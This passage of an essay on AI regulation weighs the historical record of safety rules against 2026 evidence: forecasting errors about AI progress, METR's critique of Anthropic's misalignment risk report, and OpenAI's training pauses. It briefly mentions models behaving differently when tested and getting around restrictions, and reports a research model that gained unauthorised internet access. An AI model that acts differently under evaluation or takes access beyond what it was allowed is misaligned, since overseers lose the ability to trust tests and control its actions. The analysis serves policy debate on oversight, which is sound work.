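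The most fundamental difference is that AI systems can act. A model may recognise a test and behave differently during it, or find a way around a restriction while pursuing a goal. This would make safety tests less reliable than they were for boilers or medicines. None of the fifteen rules had to deal with this problem, so their record may understate the risk that AI rules will be too weak.

The case for applying the record to AI is that most of the failures were institutional. Legislators can again write vague standards, withhold powers that regulators need, or ask one agency both to promote an industry and to regulate it. The record is therefore a better guide to how AI rules might fail than to how often they will prove premature, because that depends on whether the predicted dangers are real.

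### What 2026 added

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored eighteen months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Professional forecasters and the public had greatly underestimated AI progress. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and only company leaders overestimated it, though slightly. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September.

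These errors strengthen the case for acting early, because a government that waits for a capability to arrive may have less time than it expects. Brookings, for instance, had reassured readers that research towards human-like AI was advancing more slowly than feared. But forecasting a capability is different from forecasting harm. Faster progress also brings benefits sooner, which makes an unnecessary restriction more harmful, and fixed thresholds go out of date faster. Todd's results therefore support early rules that are easy to revise more than strict ones.

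That month, the evaluation group METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would detect a higher risk.

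Passing a weak test is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and a test clears 95 per cent of safe models. If the test catches only half of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 5.5 per cent. If it catches 95 per cent of them, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.6 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but METR's doubts suggest that developers' tests are closer to the first case than developers would like.

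The review gives a reason to start on rules now. If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, that reassurance will disappear as they improve, and safeguards will take time to develop. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Laws that rely on published frameworks may therefore miss important weaknesses, and giving independent auditors access could be more useful than requiring another public document. However, METR agreed that the risk was currently low, so its review does not support an immediate ban.

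By July 2026, OpenAI had suspended internal use of a new model after incidents during long tasks, and its experience is evidence about pauses. The company turned the failures into new tests, rebuilt its monitoring to follow whole sequences of actions, and found that improving on those tests made the model safer in use. It found the faults while few people were using the model, which is how economists hope a small trial will work.

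The next pauses affected training. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it now trains such models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

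These pauses weaken the claim that a leading developer has too much to lose by stopping. They were short and reversible, and unlike the 2023 letter, they responded to specific problems inside one company. But the September pause came after containment had failed, so it was also a correction after an incident. OpenAI itself decided when to stop and resume. A competitor with the same problem might have carried on, and only a rule could have required it to stop.
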